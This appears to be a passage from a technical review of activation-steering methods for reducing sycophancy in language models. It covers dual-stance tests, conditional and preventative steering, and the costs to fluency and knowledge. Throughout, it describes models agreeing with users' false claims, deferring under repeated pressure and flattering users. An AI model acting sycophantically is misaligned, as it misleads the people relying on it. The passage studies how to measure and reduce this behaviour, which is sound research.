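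The different kinds of sycophancy also don't vary together across models. *ELEPHANT* reports that earlier work found twice as much factual sycophancy in an 8B Llama model as in a 70B one, but that the two models have similar scores for social sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least socially sycophantic model in the study, although an earlier benchmark of explicit sycophancy had ranked it as the most sycophantic. If a low score on one kind doesn't predict a low score on another in unsteered models, there is little reason to assume that a vector will lower both.

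### Long conversations

The longest conversations in these steering experiments have two user messages, a claim and an objection. There seems to be no published test of a sycophancy vector over ten or twenty turns, although longer conversations give users more chances to pressure a model into agreeing.

A model that rarely gives in on a single reply can still be likely to give in at some point if the user keeps objecting. Baez and colleagues reached a 7% rate of opinion sycophancy with two vectors. If a user objected ten times and the model had an independent 7% chance of giving in each time, it would give in at least once in 52% of conversations. At 14%, the lowest rate with the combined vector, it would do so in 78%.

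The chances of holding firm in successive replies surely aren't independent, but earlier turns could raise or lower the chance of holding firm later. A model that has held firm three times has those replies in its context, which may make the next one easier. But the user may add new arguments or become upset, and after several warm exchanges the model may be in a quite different state from the one in which the builder recorded the activations. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transfer less well when the unsteered model's behaviour has shifted, which suggests that this could weaken the vector, but they shifted behaviour with a one-sentence instruction rather than a long conversation.

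Steering also affects later turns of a conversation, because the model reads its earlier steered replies. A slightly cold first reply could change how the user writes, or lead the model to continue in the same tone even where the vector alone would have had little effect. Tests that start every prompt from a fixed history can't detect these effects.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) measured social sycophancy over many turns. Simulated users gradually disclosed personal matters, and three judge models scored each reply for validation, indirectness and framing by majority vote, using *ELEPHANT*'s instructions. The paper left out moral sycophancy, which has to be tested with the same conflict told from both sides. Running these conversations with and without a steering vector would show whether the vector's effect lasts.

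## Less sycophancy or less agreement

A vector that works on new prompts can still do harm if it also stops the model from agreeing when it should. Much of what people tell an assistant is true or reasonable, and the assistant should agree with it. A vector is specific if it reduces sycophantic agreement without reducing warranted agreement.

Most of the tests described so far can't distinguish less sycophancy from less agreement, because a model that answered no to everything would score well on them. The 16 factual claims that Kelkar and colleagues checked were too few and too easy to settle the question.

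### Asking about both sides

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, the independent researcher Matthew Buchan sets out three hypotheses about a vector that lowers agreement. It may reduce only deference to the user, leaving agreement with true statements unchanged. It may push every answer towards "no", so that deference and agreement with true statements fall equally. Or it may weaken agreement in general but affect some kinds much more than others. All three predict less sycophancy, so a test of sycophancy alone can't distinguish between them.

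Dual-stance evaluation presents each topic twice, with the user taking opposite sides. For example, the user thinks the Earth is flat in one prompt and round in the other, and both prompts ask if the model agrees. Without steering, Llama 3 8B agreed with the flat Earth in 0% of trials and with the round Earth in 100%. If a vector made the model disagree with everything, agreement with the flat Earth would stay at 0%, and an evaluator who tested only that side would see no damage. Agreement with the round Earth would drop from 100% to 0%.

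The second prompt also helps identify sycophancy on matters of taste. Llama agreed in 90% of trials that books are better than movies but in only 16% that movies are better than books, so it seems to prefer books. On pets, it agreed in 100% of trials that cats are better and in 95% that dogs are, which looks more like deference.

### The result on Llama 3

Buchan tested 25 topics, each with two opposite statements. Six topics were matters of taste, seven were matters of opinion, such as remote work, on which training may have given the model a preference, six were common misconceptions, and six were settled facts. Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, share its genuine opinion, and answer yes or no before explaining. The 20 trials for each statement differed only through random sampling.

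Buchan built the vector from residual stream activations at layer 8 of 32, recorded at the last token of the prompt. The vector is the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed, so adding it should reduce agreement. The main test multiplied this raw difference by α = 2.

Seven topics counted as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. On these topics, agreement fell by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2%. Agreement with true statements of settled fact fell by 14.3% from a baseline of 95.7%. The baselines were similar, so the larger drop in sycophantic agreement wasn't due to a higher starting point. The result fits the third hypothesis.

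Steering removed about 83 percentage points of sycophantic agreement and 14 points of warranted agreement, a ratio of about six to one. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, leaving this vector on all the time would do more harm than good when statements that deserve agreement outnumber those that don't by more than six to one, which could easily happen in ordinary use.

The paper gives several other figures for true statements, which come from different analyses:

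| Analysis | α | True statements | Agreement with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison at similar baselines | 2 | apparently 5 | falls by 14.3% |
| Average over settled facts | 2 | 6 | falls by 20% |
| Sweep over strengths | 1, 2 | 6 | 78%, 72% |
| Casual prompt | 1 | 3 | 100% to 96.6% |
| Neutral prompt | 1 | 3 | 100% to 70% |
| Expert prompt | 1 | 3 | 100% to 93.3% |

The falls of 14.3% and 20% probably differ because of one statement, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time. The unsteered model agreed with it in only 55% of trials. The published baselines for the other five facts average 95.7%, and including the dinosaur statement lowers the average to 88.9%. A 20% fall from 88.9% gives 71%, close to the 72% in the sweep, a separate run with ten trials per statement.

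In the sweep, weaker steering was also a poor way to make the effect more specific to sycophancy. Lowering α from 2 to 1 raised sycophantic agreement from 9% to 33%, but raised agreement with true statements by only six points.

Some of the loss may come from the scoring. Two of the six true facts, the one about dinosaurs and the one that vaccines do not cause autism, contain a "not", and these two had the lowest baselines. A reply that begins "No" may be agreeing with such a statement, as in "no, they don't", but the scoring counts it as disagreement.

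A random vector might also have caused part of the loss. On a subset of items, random steering produced a gap of only 7.3 points between the falls in sycophantic and factual agreement, compared with 74.6 for the real vector. The gap therefore depends on the vector's direction. But Buchan reports only this gap, not how much a random vector lowers agreement with true statements.

### Predicting which topics give way

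Buchan also tried to predict the effect of steering from how consistently the unsteered model agreed with both sides of a topic, measured by the lower of its two agreement rates. This rate was 95% for cats and dogs, 16% for books and movies, and 0% for the shape of the Earth. Across the 25 topics, it had a correlation of 0.88 with the size of the steering effect. A line fitted to those topics predicted the effects on 12 new ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual values. The main exception was the ethics of zoos, where the model agreed with both sides in at least 73% of trials, but steering lowered agreement by only 24%, compared with the predicted 72%.

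These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because agreement can fall further on a topic where it starts high on both sides. In the published baselines, the lower of the two rates has a correlation of 0.92 with their average. If the effect on a topic is the average fall over its two sides, which the paper doesn't specify, a vector that removed the same fraction of all agreement would also produce a correlation of 0.92. The comparison at similar baselines is better evidence that sycophantic agreement is easier to reduce than other agreement.

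### The cost under a neutral prompt

The casual prompt produced most of the sycophancy. Buchan repeated the test at α = 1 with a neutral prompt, which gave the model no role, and an expert prompt, which asked for an expert's honest assessment. On three topics of taste, the unsteered model agreed with both sides 93% of the time under the casual prompt, 5% under the neutral one and 2% under the expert one. The model may just have been following the casual prompt's instruction to act like a friend, and agreeing with a friend about tea and coffee is fairly harmless.

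Under the neutral prompt, the vector had only five points of sycophancy to remove, but it lowered agreement with true statements by 30 points. None of the three statements (that the Earth is round, that humans cause climate change and that the moon landing was real) contains a "not", so the scoring problem can't explain this fall. However, the 70% rate is only 21 of 30 answers, and most of the lost agreement could come from one statement.

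Buchan suggests that the casual setting partly protects factual agreement from the vector. Alternatively, the vector may transfer badly because it was built only from activations under the casual prompt. Either way, a test under a prompt that encourages sycophancy may show a large benefit and little harm, while ordinary users get the reverse.

### Whether the model separates the two kinds of agreement

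The vector might lack specificity because the model doesn't distinguish sycophantic from factual agreement. To check, Buchan collected layer 8 activations for each kind and found their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. The leading k components span a subspace. The overlap between two such subspaces is

G = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the angles between them. G is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. With k = 10, the overlap was 0.153, compared with an average of 0.317 when Buchan split the same activations at random. Yet the steering vector lay about equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic one and 33% in the factual one. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that adding this vector can't make use of the difference.

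The comparison with random splits doesn't fully support this conclusion. A random split puts trials of the same prompt into both groups, whereas the real split puts pets and hot drinks in one group and evolution and the moon landing in the other. Any two groups with different subjects might overlap less than random halves. The factual group also contains only six different prompts.

Nobody has yet replicated these results on a second model. Buchan tried Mistral 7B, which without steering showed a similar pattern of sycophantic and opinionated topics. But at α = 2 the vector lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, a drop too small for a useful test of specificity. The evidence therefore comes from one author, one compressed 8-billion-parameter model and a few dozen short statements.

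### An earlier sign in Llama 2

Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had already found something similar in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, which studied how easily misleading explanations fool language models and whether sycophancy was the reason. They applied the sycophancy vectors from the CAA paper at layer 15 of the Llama 2 chat models, at strengths of −1 and +1. The models then judged whether a proposed answer to an exam question was correct. The table shows how often they judged the answer correct when they saw no explanation.

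| Model | Proposed answer | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | right | 77.2% | 99.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | wrong | 75.9% | 99.8% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | right | 47.2% | 93.1% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | wrong | 35.5% | 92.1% | 2.6% |

Subtracting the vector cut the 7B model's acceptance of falsehoods from 76% to 6%, but the model had started rejecting nearly everything, including right answers. Testing only wrong answers would have missed this. The pattern looks like the uniform disagreement of Buchan's second hypothesis.

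The result is less damning than it appears, because the 7B model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones even without steering, so the vector had little knowledge to override. The 13B model did somewhat better. It accepted right answers 11.7 points more often than wrong ones, and subtracting the vector reduced this gap to 5.8 points. The task also required a one-word answer, "true" or "false", and had no user to please, so the vector may mainly have shifted the model toward one of those words. Heitkoetter and colleagues found no conclusive gain in resistance to misleading explanations.

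### Separate vectors for true and false claims

Treating the two kinds of agreement as different behaviours might make a more selective vector possible. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate vectors for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims (genuine agreement) and exaggerated praise. Their main data paired simple arithmetic and factual questions with a user's claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim, so that ignorance wouldn't count as sycophancy.

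Each vector is the average activation at the end of replies that show the behaviour, minus the average for replies that don't. The replies subtracted to make the sycophancy vector therefore include genuine agreement. Buchan's vector, by contrast, compares agreement with disagreement whether or not the claim is true, so it must contain general agreement. The standard CAA items have a similar weakness, because none of them has a user who is plainly right.

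In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The praise vector was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

A cosine near zero doesn't prove that the model has separate mechanisms for sycophantic and genuine agreement. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one that is 1 when the model agrees and one that is 1 when the claim is false. Sycophantic agreement is (1, 1), genuine agreement is (1, 0), and the two kinds of disagreement are (0, 1) and (0, 0). Subtracting the average of the other three cases gives (2/3, 2/3) for sycophantic agreement and (2/3, −2/3) for genuine agreement. These vectors are at right angles, but both have the same agreement component, so subtracting either would lower agreement in general.

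Steering is a better test, but the main steering experiment couldn't settle the question either. On questions it knows, the model starts out agreeing with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore added the sycophancy vector and subtracted the genuine-agreement vector, in separate tests. On Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophancy vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points on average over layers, and the most affected of the other behaviours by only 1.0. But a single vector for general agreement could also appear selective in both tests. Agreement with true claims had little room to rise and agreement with false ones had little room to fall, so adding the vector would mainly affect agreement with false claims, and subtracting it would mainly affect agreement with true ones.

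A harder test on 2,451 TruthfulQA prompts avoids part of this problem because the unsteered model often gave in. The table shows the share of each kind of reply, with steering at layer 46 and α multiplying the raw difference.

| Vector | α | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Sycophantic agreement | −32 | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Sycophantic agreement | +32 | 52.7% | 6.3% |
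| Genuine agreement | −32 | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Genuine agreement | +32 | 50.7% | 9.1% |

Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised agreement with true claims by almost half and barely changed agreement with false ones. Adding the sycophancy vector mostly affected false claims. One general agreement vector could not easily produce both results, so they are evidence that genuine agreement and sycophancy can be controlled separately.

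This result is weaker evidence for a usable remedy. Subtracting the sycophancy vector removed only about a tenth of the sycophantic agreement. Genuine agreement fell by 0.2 points, or about five replies, a 3% loss from a very low starting point. The vector passed this two-sided test, but its effects were small, and both were much larger with Buchan's vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested five-turn conversations, but there they steered the model only towards sycophancy.

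### Steering only when a trigger fires

Another way to protect warranted agreement is to leave the vector off most of the time. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a second vector c, the condition vector, which represents a type of prompt. At a chosen layer, the system compares the activation h with c and steers only if the comparison passes a threshold θ:

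h' = h + f · α · v

Here f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The published measure is the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which simplifies to |cos(h, c)|. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a non-linear function to the projection. They search for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separate the two types of prompt in the training data.

In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Lee and colleagues did not test it on sycophancy, where the trigger is harder to define. Harmful requests are often recognisable from their subject, but a user who wrongly insists that a date is 1912 may use the same words as one who is right, so a trigger that detects insistence will fire on both.

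Even a good detector can fire mostly on the wrong messages if sycophancy is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages contain a mistaken claim that the model would accept. A detector that catches 90% of these and fires on 5% of the rest will fire correctly 45 times and wrongly about 48 times.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the idea on sycophancy. The method steers attention heads, as Genadi and colleagues did, and uses two detectors that check the user's latest message, one for false claims and one for pressure. Each detector outputs a number between 0 and 1 that scales the corresponding steering, which fades after the first few tokens of the reply.

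The test used 200 patient records and 600 sequences of up to four increasingly insistent messages in which the user contradicts the record. Without steering, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma eventually agreed with the user in 570 sequences. With steering, it kept to the record for more messages in 551 sequences and for fewer in 12. For Gemma 3 12B, those last two counts were 487 and 48. On ordinary questions, the pressure detector was triggered only about 2% of the time, and the replies hardly changed.

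Tripathi and colleagues also checked whether steering makes the model resist valid corrections. They inserted a wrong answer into 100 conversations and had the user ask the model to check the record again. Gemma never denied what the record said, and MedGemma did so twice. But the pressure detector's average output was about 0.5 on both models even though the user was right to object, so it evidently doesn't distinguish justified from unjustified pressure very well. The models probably recovered because the correct answer was in the prompt, which isn't the case in most conversations.

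In these correction cases, the user never said what the right answer was. A full two-sided test would include users who insist on a true fact as firmly as other users insist on a false one. Conditional steering has passed such a test for refusals, but apparently nobody has run one for sycophancy.

### Warmth without endorsement

Agreement with a factual claim is fairly easy to score, but agreement with a personal decision can be harder. Suppose a user writes that her mother died in the spring, that she wants to put her savings into a friend's café because her mother always loved the place, and that this is surely the right decision. A good reply might be warm without endorsing the plan. It could offer condolences and say that her wish makes sense, then point out that she could lose the money and doesn't have to decide yet.

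A vector built from ordinary examples will probably mix warmth with agreement. The vector in the toy example at the start did this: it was (4, 3, 0), where the first number is agreement and the second is warmth. Subtracting it would make the reply to the grieving user both more critical and colder.

A builder could try to prevent this by writing pairs in which both replies are equally warm and only one endorses the plan. Another option is to build a separate warmth vector w and remove its component from the sycophancy vector:

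v' = v − (v · w / |w|²) w

With w = (0, 1, 0), the toy vector becomes (4, 0, 0), which changes agreement but not warmth. In a real model, later layers may still combine the two, so the builder would have to check the replies.

For each of their three behaviours, Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly removed the directions of the other two before steering, and each vector still affected its own behaviour. In the TruthfulQA test, a praise vector changed agreement by no more than 0.2 points in either direction. This suggests that an operator might reduce flattery without making the model more argumentative. But the study left out emotional validation, and comforting someone in mourning is quite different from giving a professor exaggerated praise for simple subtraction.

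Scores for social sycophancy may also improve when a model becomes less warm. Yang and colleagues used a score with four *ELEPHANT* measures, two of which count how often the model validates the user's feelings.

A dual-stance test for such cases would keep the user's feelings the same and change the merits of the plan. In one version the grieving user puts all her savings into the café, and in the other she spends a small sum she can afford on a memorial dinner there. Judges would rate warmth and endorsement separately. A vector that reduces only sycophancy should lower endorsement of the first plan, leave endorsement of the second unchanged, and keep both replies equally warm.

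Even then, the judges would face some cases without a clear answer. If a user has shouted at a waiter, telling them "I can see why you were angry" may be simple kindness, or they may take it as permission. That depends on the rest of the reply, so a judge would have to rate the whole reply. A vector that suppresses every such sentence would remove some that users needed.

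## Steering strength, fluency and knowledge

Even a vector that preserved all warranted agreement could ruin a reply if applied too strongly. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B with one of their role vectors at a strength of 500, the model kept repeating the phrase "the truth that is the truth". Steering can also do damage at strengths well below those that make the text unreadable, and some kinds of damage are harder to notice than others.

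### Why a large push breaks the output

Training fits a model's later layers to the activations that ordinary text produces. Weak steering keeps activations close to these, but strong steering moves them far away, where training never determined what the layers should do.

Part of the damage is simple arithmetic. In Llama, Qwen and most similar models, each block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it, so a long added vector shrinks everything else. Let r be the length of the push divided by the length of the original activation. If the two are at right angles, the rescaling leaves the original content at

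1 / √(1 + r²)

of its former size. This is 99.5% for r = 0.1, 71% for r = 1 and 20% for r = 5. The original content includes the user's question, the words written so far and the grammar of the current sentence. With a very strong push, the stream looks much the same at every position, which may be why broken models so often loop.

The damage also builds up over a reply. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so a slightly odd word makes the following words odder. Steering that leaves the first sentence intact may still damage the tenth.

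Fluency also depends on the layer where the vector is applied. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested the same strengths at eight depths on 60 questions. They counted a reply as degenerate if it was nearly empty or highly repetitive. On Mistral 7B, subtracting 2.5 units of a sycophancy vector made 98% of replies degenerate at layer 8 and 63% at layer 16, but none at layers 18 to 28. A vector of fixed length is larger relative to the activations in early layers, and more layers remain to amplify the disturbance.

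### The usable range

A vector's usable range is the set of strengths at which the trait has changed by a worthwhile amount but coherence and accuracy haven't yet fallen. Finding it requires several measurements at each strength. Here is an invented dose-response curve:

| α | Sycophancy (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | Knowledge questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 92 | 70% |
| −0.5 | 57 | 92 | 70% |
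| −1 | 46 | 91 | 70% |
| −1.5 | 34 | 90 | 66% |
| −2 | 25 | 82 | 59% |
| −3 | 14 | 50 | 41% |
| −4 | 4 | 10 | 26% |

If an operator wants sycophancy to fall by at least 10 points and will accept a loss of up to two points on the other measures, −1 is the only strength in the table that qualifies. At −1.5 the replies still read well, but the model's knowledge score has fallen by four points, so an evaluator who checked only coherence would steer too hard. The sycophancy score is lowest at −4, where the model writes almost nothing readable and does little better than guessing on four-option questions.

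This mistake is easy to make. Kelkar and colleagues chose each vector's strength by how far its effect was from the average effect of random vectors, without taking signs of degraded output into account. For the vector that produced the loop, this led them to choose the strongest setting they had tried.

A smooth curve doesn't show where the usable range of steering strengths ends. Baez and colleagues mostly found nearly straight lines, but only over strengths at which the judge could still classify the replies, so we can't tell from their results what happens outside that range.

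If increasing the steering strength lowers accuracy before it starts to change the trait, no strength is worth using, however large the effect on the trait becomes at higher strengths.

### Comparing strengths between studies

A published value of α can't be copied directly to another model. Two common methods put strengths on a shared scale. One divides the length of the push by the typical length of an activation, which gives the ratio r above. The other divides it by the standard deviation of ordinary activations along the vector, which measures how unusual the new position is in that direction.

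A push can be small on one of these scales and large on the other. Suppose activations in a model have a typical length of 200, and an operator adds 20 units along a vector of length 1. Then r is 0.1, which seems small. But if ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 4 along that vector, the push is five standard deviations, well beyond almost anything the later layers have processed. If the standard deviation is 20, the same push is only one standard deviation.

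Kelkar and colleagues roughly followed the first approach, and Yang and colleagues the second. Genadi and colleagues multiplied a direction of length 1 by both α and a scaling factor σ, so their α isn't a length either.

Steering strength also depends on the number of steered layers. Sharma and colleagues added their vector at three consecutive layers. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so after the third layer the total addition is roughly three times the stated α. Some studies steer every layer, which makes a coefficient of 2 not comparable to a coefficient of 2 at a single layer.

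Even with one recipe, models tolerate very different strengths. Sharma and colleagues steered four models around layer 20, with a vector of length 1 and ten strengths from −6 to 30:

| Model | At most 20% degenerate replies | At least 80% degenerate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | −6, and 6 or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | 20 or more |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | none |
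| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | none |

Llama fell between the two limits at −6 and in most tests at 6. Some of the differences might disappear after normalisation, because the four models' activations probably differ in length.

The 20% limit was a rule for reporting results, and it is far too high for a product. Even if 2% of replies were degenerate and the failures were independent, 18% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one degenerate reply.

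### Subtracting the vector in an assistant with memory

Sharma and colleagues studied assistants that store what users have told them. A stored belief can make a model sycophantic even if the user doesn't repeat it. Their benchmark has 1,550 questions in five tasks, and each prompt includes retrieved memories. Three of the tasks measure sycophancy, which here means endorsing a stored misconception, applying a preference where it doesn't belong, or trusting a memory over the evidence.

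The researchers built each model's vector from 100 pairs of written answers. In each pair, one answer endorsed a user's false belief and the other corrected it. They also tested a filter in which another language model kept, rewrote or dropped each memory before the steered model read it. Three judge models rated the replies.

The most promising result came from Llama 3.1 8B with the filter on. Subtracting 1.5 units of the vector lowered the average sycophancy rate across judges from 35.8% to 31.3%. Average accuracy on the five tasks barely changed, going from 44.0% to 43.3%. The next table compares the same 149 questions with and without steering.

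| Judge | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Stopped being sycophantic | Became sycophantic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 27.5% | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 38.9% | 15 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 27.5% | 10 | 7 | 0.63 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Of the replies that changed category, 29% to 41% became sycophantic, depending on the judge. Tan and colleagues had found the same kind of reversed effects on forced-choice questions.

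Without the filter, the same subtraction seems to have made Llama slightly worse. Its rate rose from 56.3% to 57.8% according to DeepSeek and from 53.0% to 55.5% according to Gemini. Sharma and colleagues ran 600 paired tests of negative strengths across all four models. None showed a significant reduction after correction for multiple testing, and two showed a significant increase.

With stronger subtraction, at −6, Llama's average sycophancy rate without the filter was 49.9%, compared with 57.4% unsteered, but its accuracy fell from 36.1% to 22.1%. At least a quarter of its replies were degenerate, so they were excluded from both the sycophancy and accuracy figures. If sycophancy rate were the only measure, −6 would look like the best setting.

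These null results don't rule out a small benefit. With the filter on, each sycophancy rate was based on about 150 questions, so it was uncertain by about eight points either way. One of the three tasks was also so hard that most models sided with the memory nearly every time, which would hide a modest improvement. The judges disagreed about what counts as sycophancy. Qwen2.5 wrote that camels' humps primarily store fat and that it is a common misconception that they store water, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answer as both correct and sycophantic.

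Adding the vector gives a clearer dose-response curve because the output of two of the models stayed readable at high strengths. The table shows averages over the three judges, without the filter.

| α | Phi-3.5 Mini, sycophancy | Phi-3.5 Mini, accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 81.0% | 40.5% | 82.2% | 41.3% |
| 6 | 82.7% | 39.0% | 82.0% | 40.9% |
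| 20 | 86.2% | 36.5% | 80.4% | 38.2% |
| 28 | 91.7% | 30.5% | 81.5% | 32.7% |
| 30 | 92.0% | 29.5% | 82.2% | 28.2% |

On Phi, sycophancy rose as accuracy fell, and the two effects are hard to separate because a sycophantic answer to these questions is often wrong. On Qwen, the overall sycophancy rate barely changed while accuracy fell by 13 points, so the vector had no usable range there, at least on this combined measure. At a strength of 28, it raised one component of the measure, the endorsement of misconceptions, but the increase was significant for only two of the three judges.

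Qwen's replies also passed the test for degenerate text at every strength, so fluent output can still be inaccurate. Phi's replies passed too, but at strengths of 20 and above, 87 to 92% of them hit the 512-token limit and stopped mid-answer.

### Steering during training instead

If steering a finished model is costly, an operator who is going to fine-tune it anyway can use preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced along with persona vectors. It works in three steps:

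1. Build the persona vector v for the unwanted trait from the model before fine-tuning.
2. During fine-tuning, add the vector to the stream on every example, h' = h + αv, and adjust the weights as usual to make the training text more probable.
3. Remove the vector and use the fine-tuned model without steering.

It may seem odd to push a model towards sycophancy in order to prevent it. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a shift of size t along v. The weights supply part of that shift, w, and the vector supplies α, so training ends when

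w + α = t

Once the operator removes the vector, only w = t − α remains. Suppose fitting the data requires a shift of t = 3. If α is 0, the model becomes more sycophantic by 3. If α is 3, the weights don't need to change along v. If α is 5, the weights shift by −2 to compensate, and the finished model is less sycophantic than the original. This arithmetic illustrates the main idea, though a real network has many directions and never fits its data exactly.

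Steering during training should do less damage than ordinary steering, for two reasons. First, the finished model runs without an added vector, so nothing pushes its activations out of range. Second, the weights can adapt to the vector during training, because garbled predictions increase the training error. But these adaptations stay in the model after the vector is removed, and they might do harm.

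Chen and colleagues reported that preventative steering suppressed unwanted traits when models were trained on data that would normally cause them, and largely preserved accuracy on the MMLU exam. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) looked for side effects that MMLU might not detect.

Their first experiment concerned hallucination (making things up) rather than sycophancy. Teaching a model facts it has never seen might also teach it to state things it is unsure of. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts that postdated its training data, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Without steering, accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%. They then compared the two kinds of steering, both applied at all layers, at the strengths that brought hallucination back to its original level.

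Subtracting the hallucination vector after training, with a coefficient of 2.0, cut accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU accuracy. Preventative steering, with a coefficient of 1.25, left accuracy on the new facts at 79% and MMLU accuracy intact. Preventative steering was clearly better here, but subtracting a vector at a single layer, as most sycophancy studies do, might have lowered accuracy less than steering all layers did.

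In a second experiment, which did include sycophancy, Chen and Arditi applied preventative steering while fine-tuning on two harmless datasets, one of correct medical answers and one of text the model had generated itself. Without steering, neither dataset made the model more sycophantic. With preventative steering, the sycophancy score fell from its modest starting level to about zero, and MMLU accuracy barely changed.

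This is what the sum above predicts for t = 0, where the weights learn a shift of −α. Harmless data doesn't push the model toward the trait, so the method trains the model away from it. That could be desirable, but a sycophancy score of zero doesn't show whether the model still agrees with users who are right. Chen and Arditi didn't test this. If the vector also contains general agreement, training could make the model less likely to agree with those users.

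### Choosing features that grow with flattery

Another way to limit damage is to change a few internal features instead of the whole residual stream. Bohacek and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their autoencoder for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features, of which 91 are active on average.

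To find the relevant features, they had the model answer each prompt neutrally, then rewrite its answer to be more sycophantic three times in a row. Starting again from the neutral answer, they had it write three increasingly dismissive versions. They kept a feature j for sycophancy if its average activation a never fell from one level to the next:

aⱼ(0) ≤ aⱼ(1) ≤ aⱼ(2) ≤ aⱼ(3)

The best-scoring version of their method then sets the chosen features to zero during generation. If none of these features is active, the stream does not change, so in principle this should harm ordinary replies less than a fixed vector does.

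The filter is weaker than it looks, because four unrelated averages fall into ascending order one time in 24. If only a tenth of the features varied at random between levels, about 270 would pass by chance. The levels are also poorly spaced. On a sycophancy scale from −10 to 10, a judge gave the neutral answers an average of 6.0 and the three sycophantic levels 9.7, 9.9 and 9.5. After the first rewrite, the replies became more extravagant (in one, the model kneels and touches its forehead to the floor) but not more sycophantic by the judge's measure.

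As a result, the chosen features mostly track flattery. Their total activation correlated at 0.75 with overt flattery but at only 0.03 with conformity to the user's beliefs, lower than for random sets of features. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the features capture sycophancy itself and not its surface. Their figures support this for flattery but not for opinion sycophancy, even though the prompts came from an opinion dataset.

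The study also lacks a direct comparison with ordinary CAA. It cites the CAA paper for its contrastive baseline, but that baseline uses sparse features picked from pairs of replies instead of the usual mean-difference vector. The baseline scored 0.45 when it added to the features and 0.47 when it set them to zero, while the best version of the new method scored 0.33 (lower is better). As with the lead over persona vectors, the gap is only a little over two standard errors.

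Bohacek and colleagues suggest that steering the whole stream harms general abilities, but they report no test of knowledge or general ability for any of the methods. They also say their method keeps the text coherent, but they give no coherence score. In their published example of success, the user offers options A and B, the steered model picks "C", and the judges found no sycophancy in that reply.

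### Four kinds of cost

That reply is readable and isn't sycophantic, but it doesn't answer the question as asked. Fluency, knowledge, instruction-following and helpfulness can each fail separately. Suppose a teacher asks for three sentences on how vaccines work, to read to a class of eight-year-olds. The reply is fluent if its sentences are well formed and don't repeat themselves, shows knowledge if they are true, follows instructions if there are three of them, and is helpful if the teacher can read it to her class. A model steered too far from agreement might write three fluent, accurate sentences about why the topic is too hard for eight-year-olds, which wouldn't help the teacher.

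| Work | Fluency | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | degenerate and cut-off replies | answers based on memories and evidence | not separately | partly, through correct use of preferences |
| Chen and Arditi | no | MMLU and new facts | no | no |
| Kelkar and colleagues | flagged collapsed settings | 16 factual claims | no | no |
| Bohacek and colleagues | no score | no | no | no |

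Kelkar and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their vectors preserve general capabilities. Genadi and colleagues found that some forms of steering lowered the accuracy of a model's first answers and often made its text worse. But none of these studies rated helpfulness directly or tracked the quality of steered replies over a long conversation.

Sharma and colleagues' results show why helpfulness should be measured separately from sycophancy. Removing all memories gave the lowest sycophancy rates, mostly because the model had none to misuse. But Llama's average accuracy was only 13.5% with no memories, compared with 44.0% when the filter removed them selectively. An assistant with no memories is much less useful because it also forgets facts that matter, such as a user's allergies. Steering could fail in the same way, by making a model ignore what the user says even when it is relevant.

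### Whether an unchanged MMLU score means no cost

Steering can impair a model's learning of new facts without changing its score on MMLU, the usual check for side effects. In the experiment on new facts, preventative steering left MMLU accuracy intact, but the model got about 140 fewer of the 1,000 new facts right than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and Arditi call this a minor side effect, and it is minor compared with the loss from ordinary steering, but it matters to a company that is fine-tuning a model to teach it those facts.

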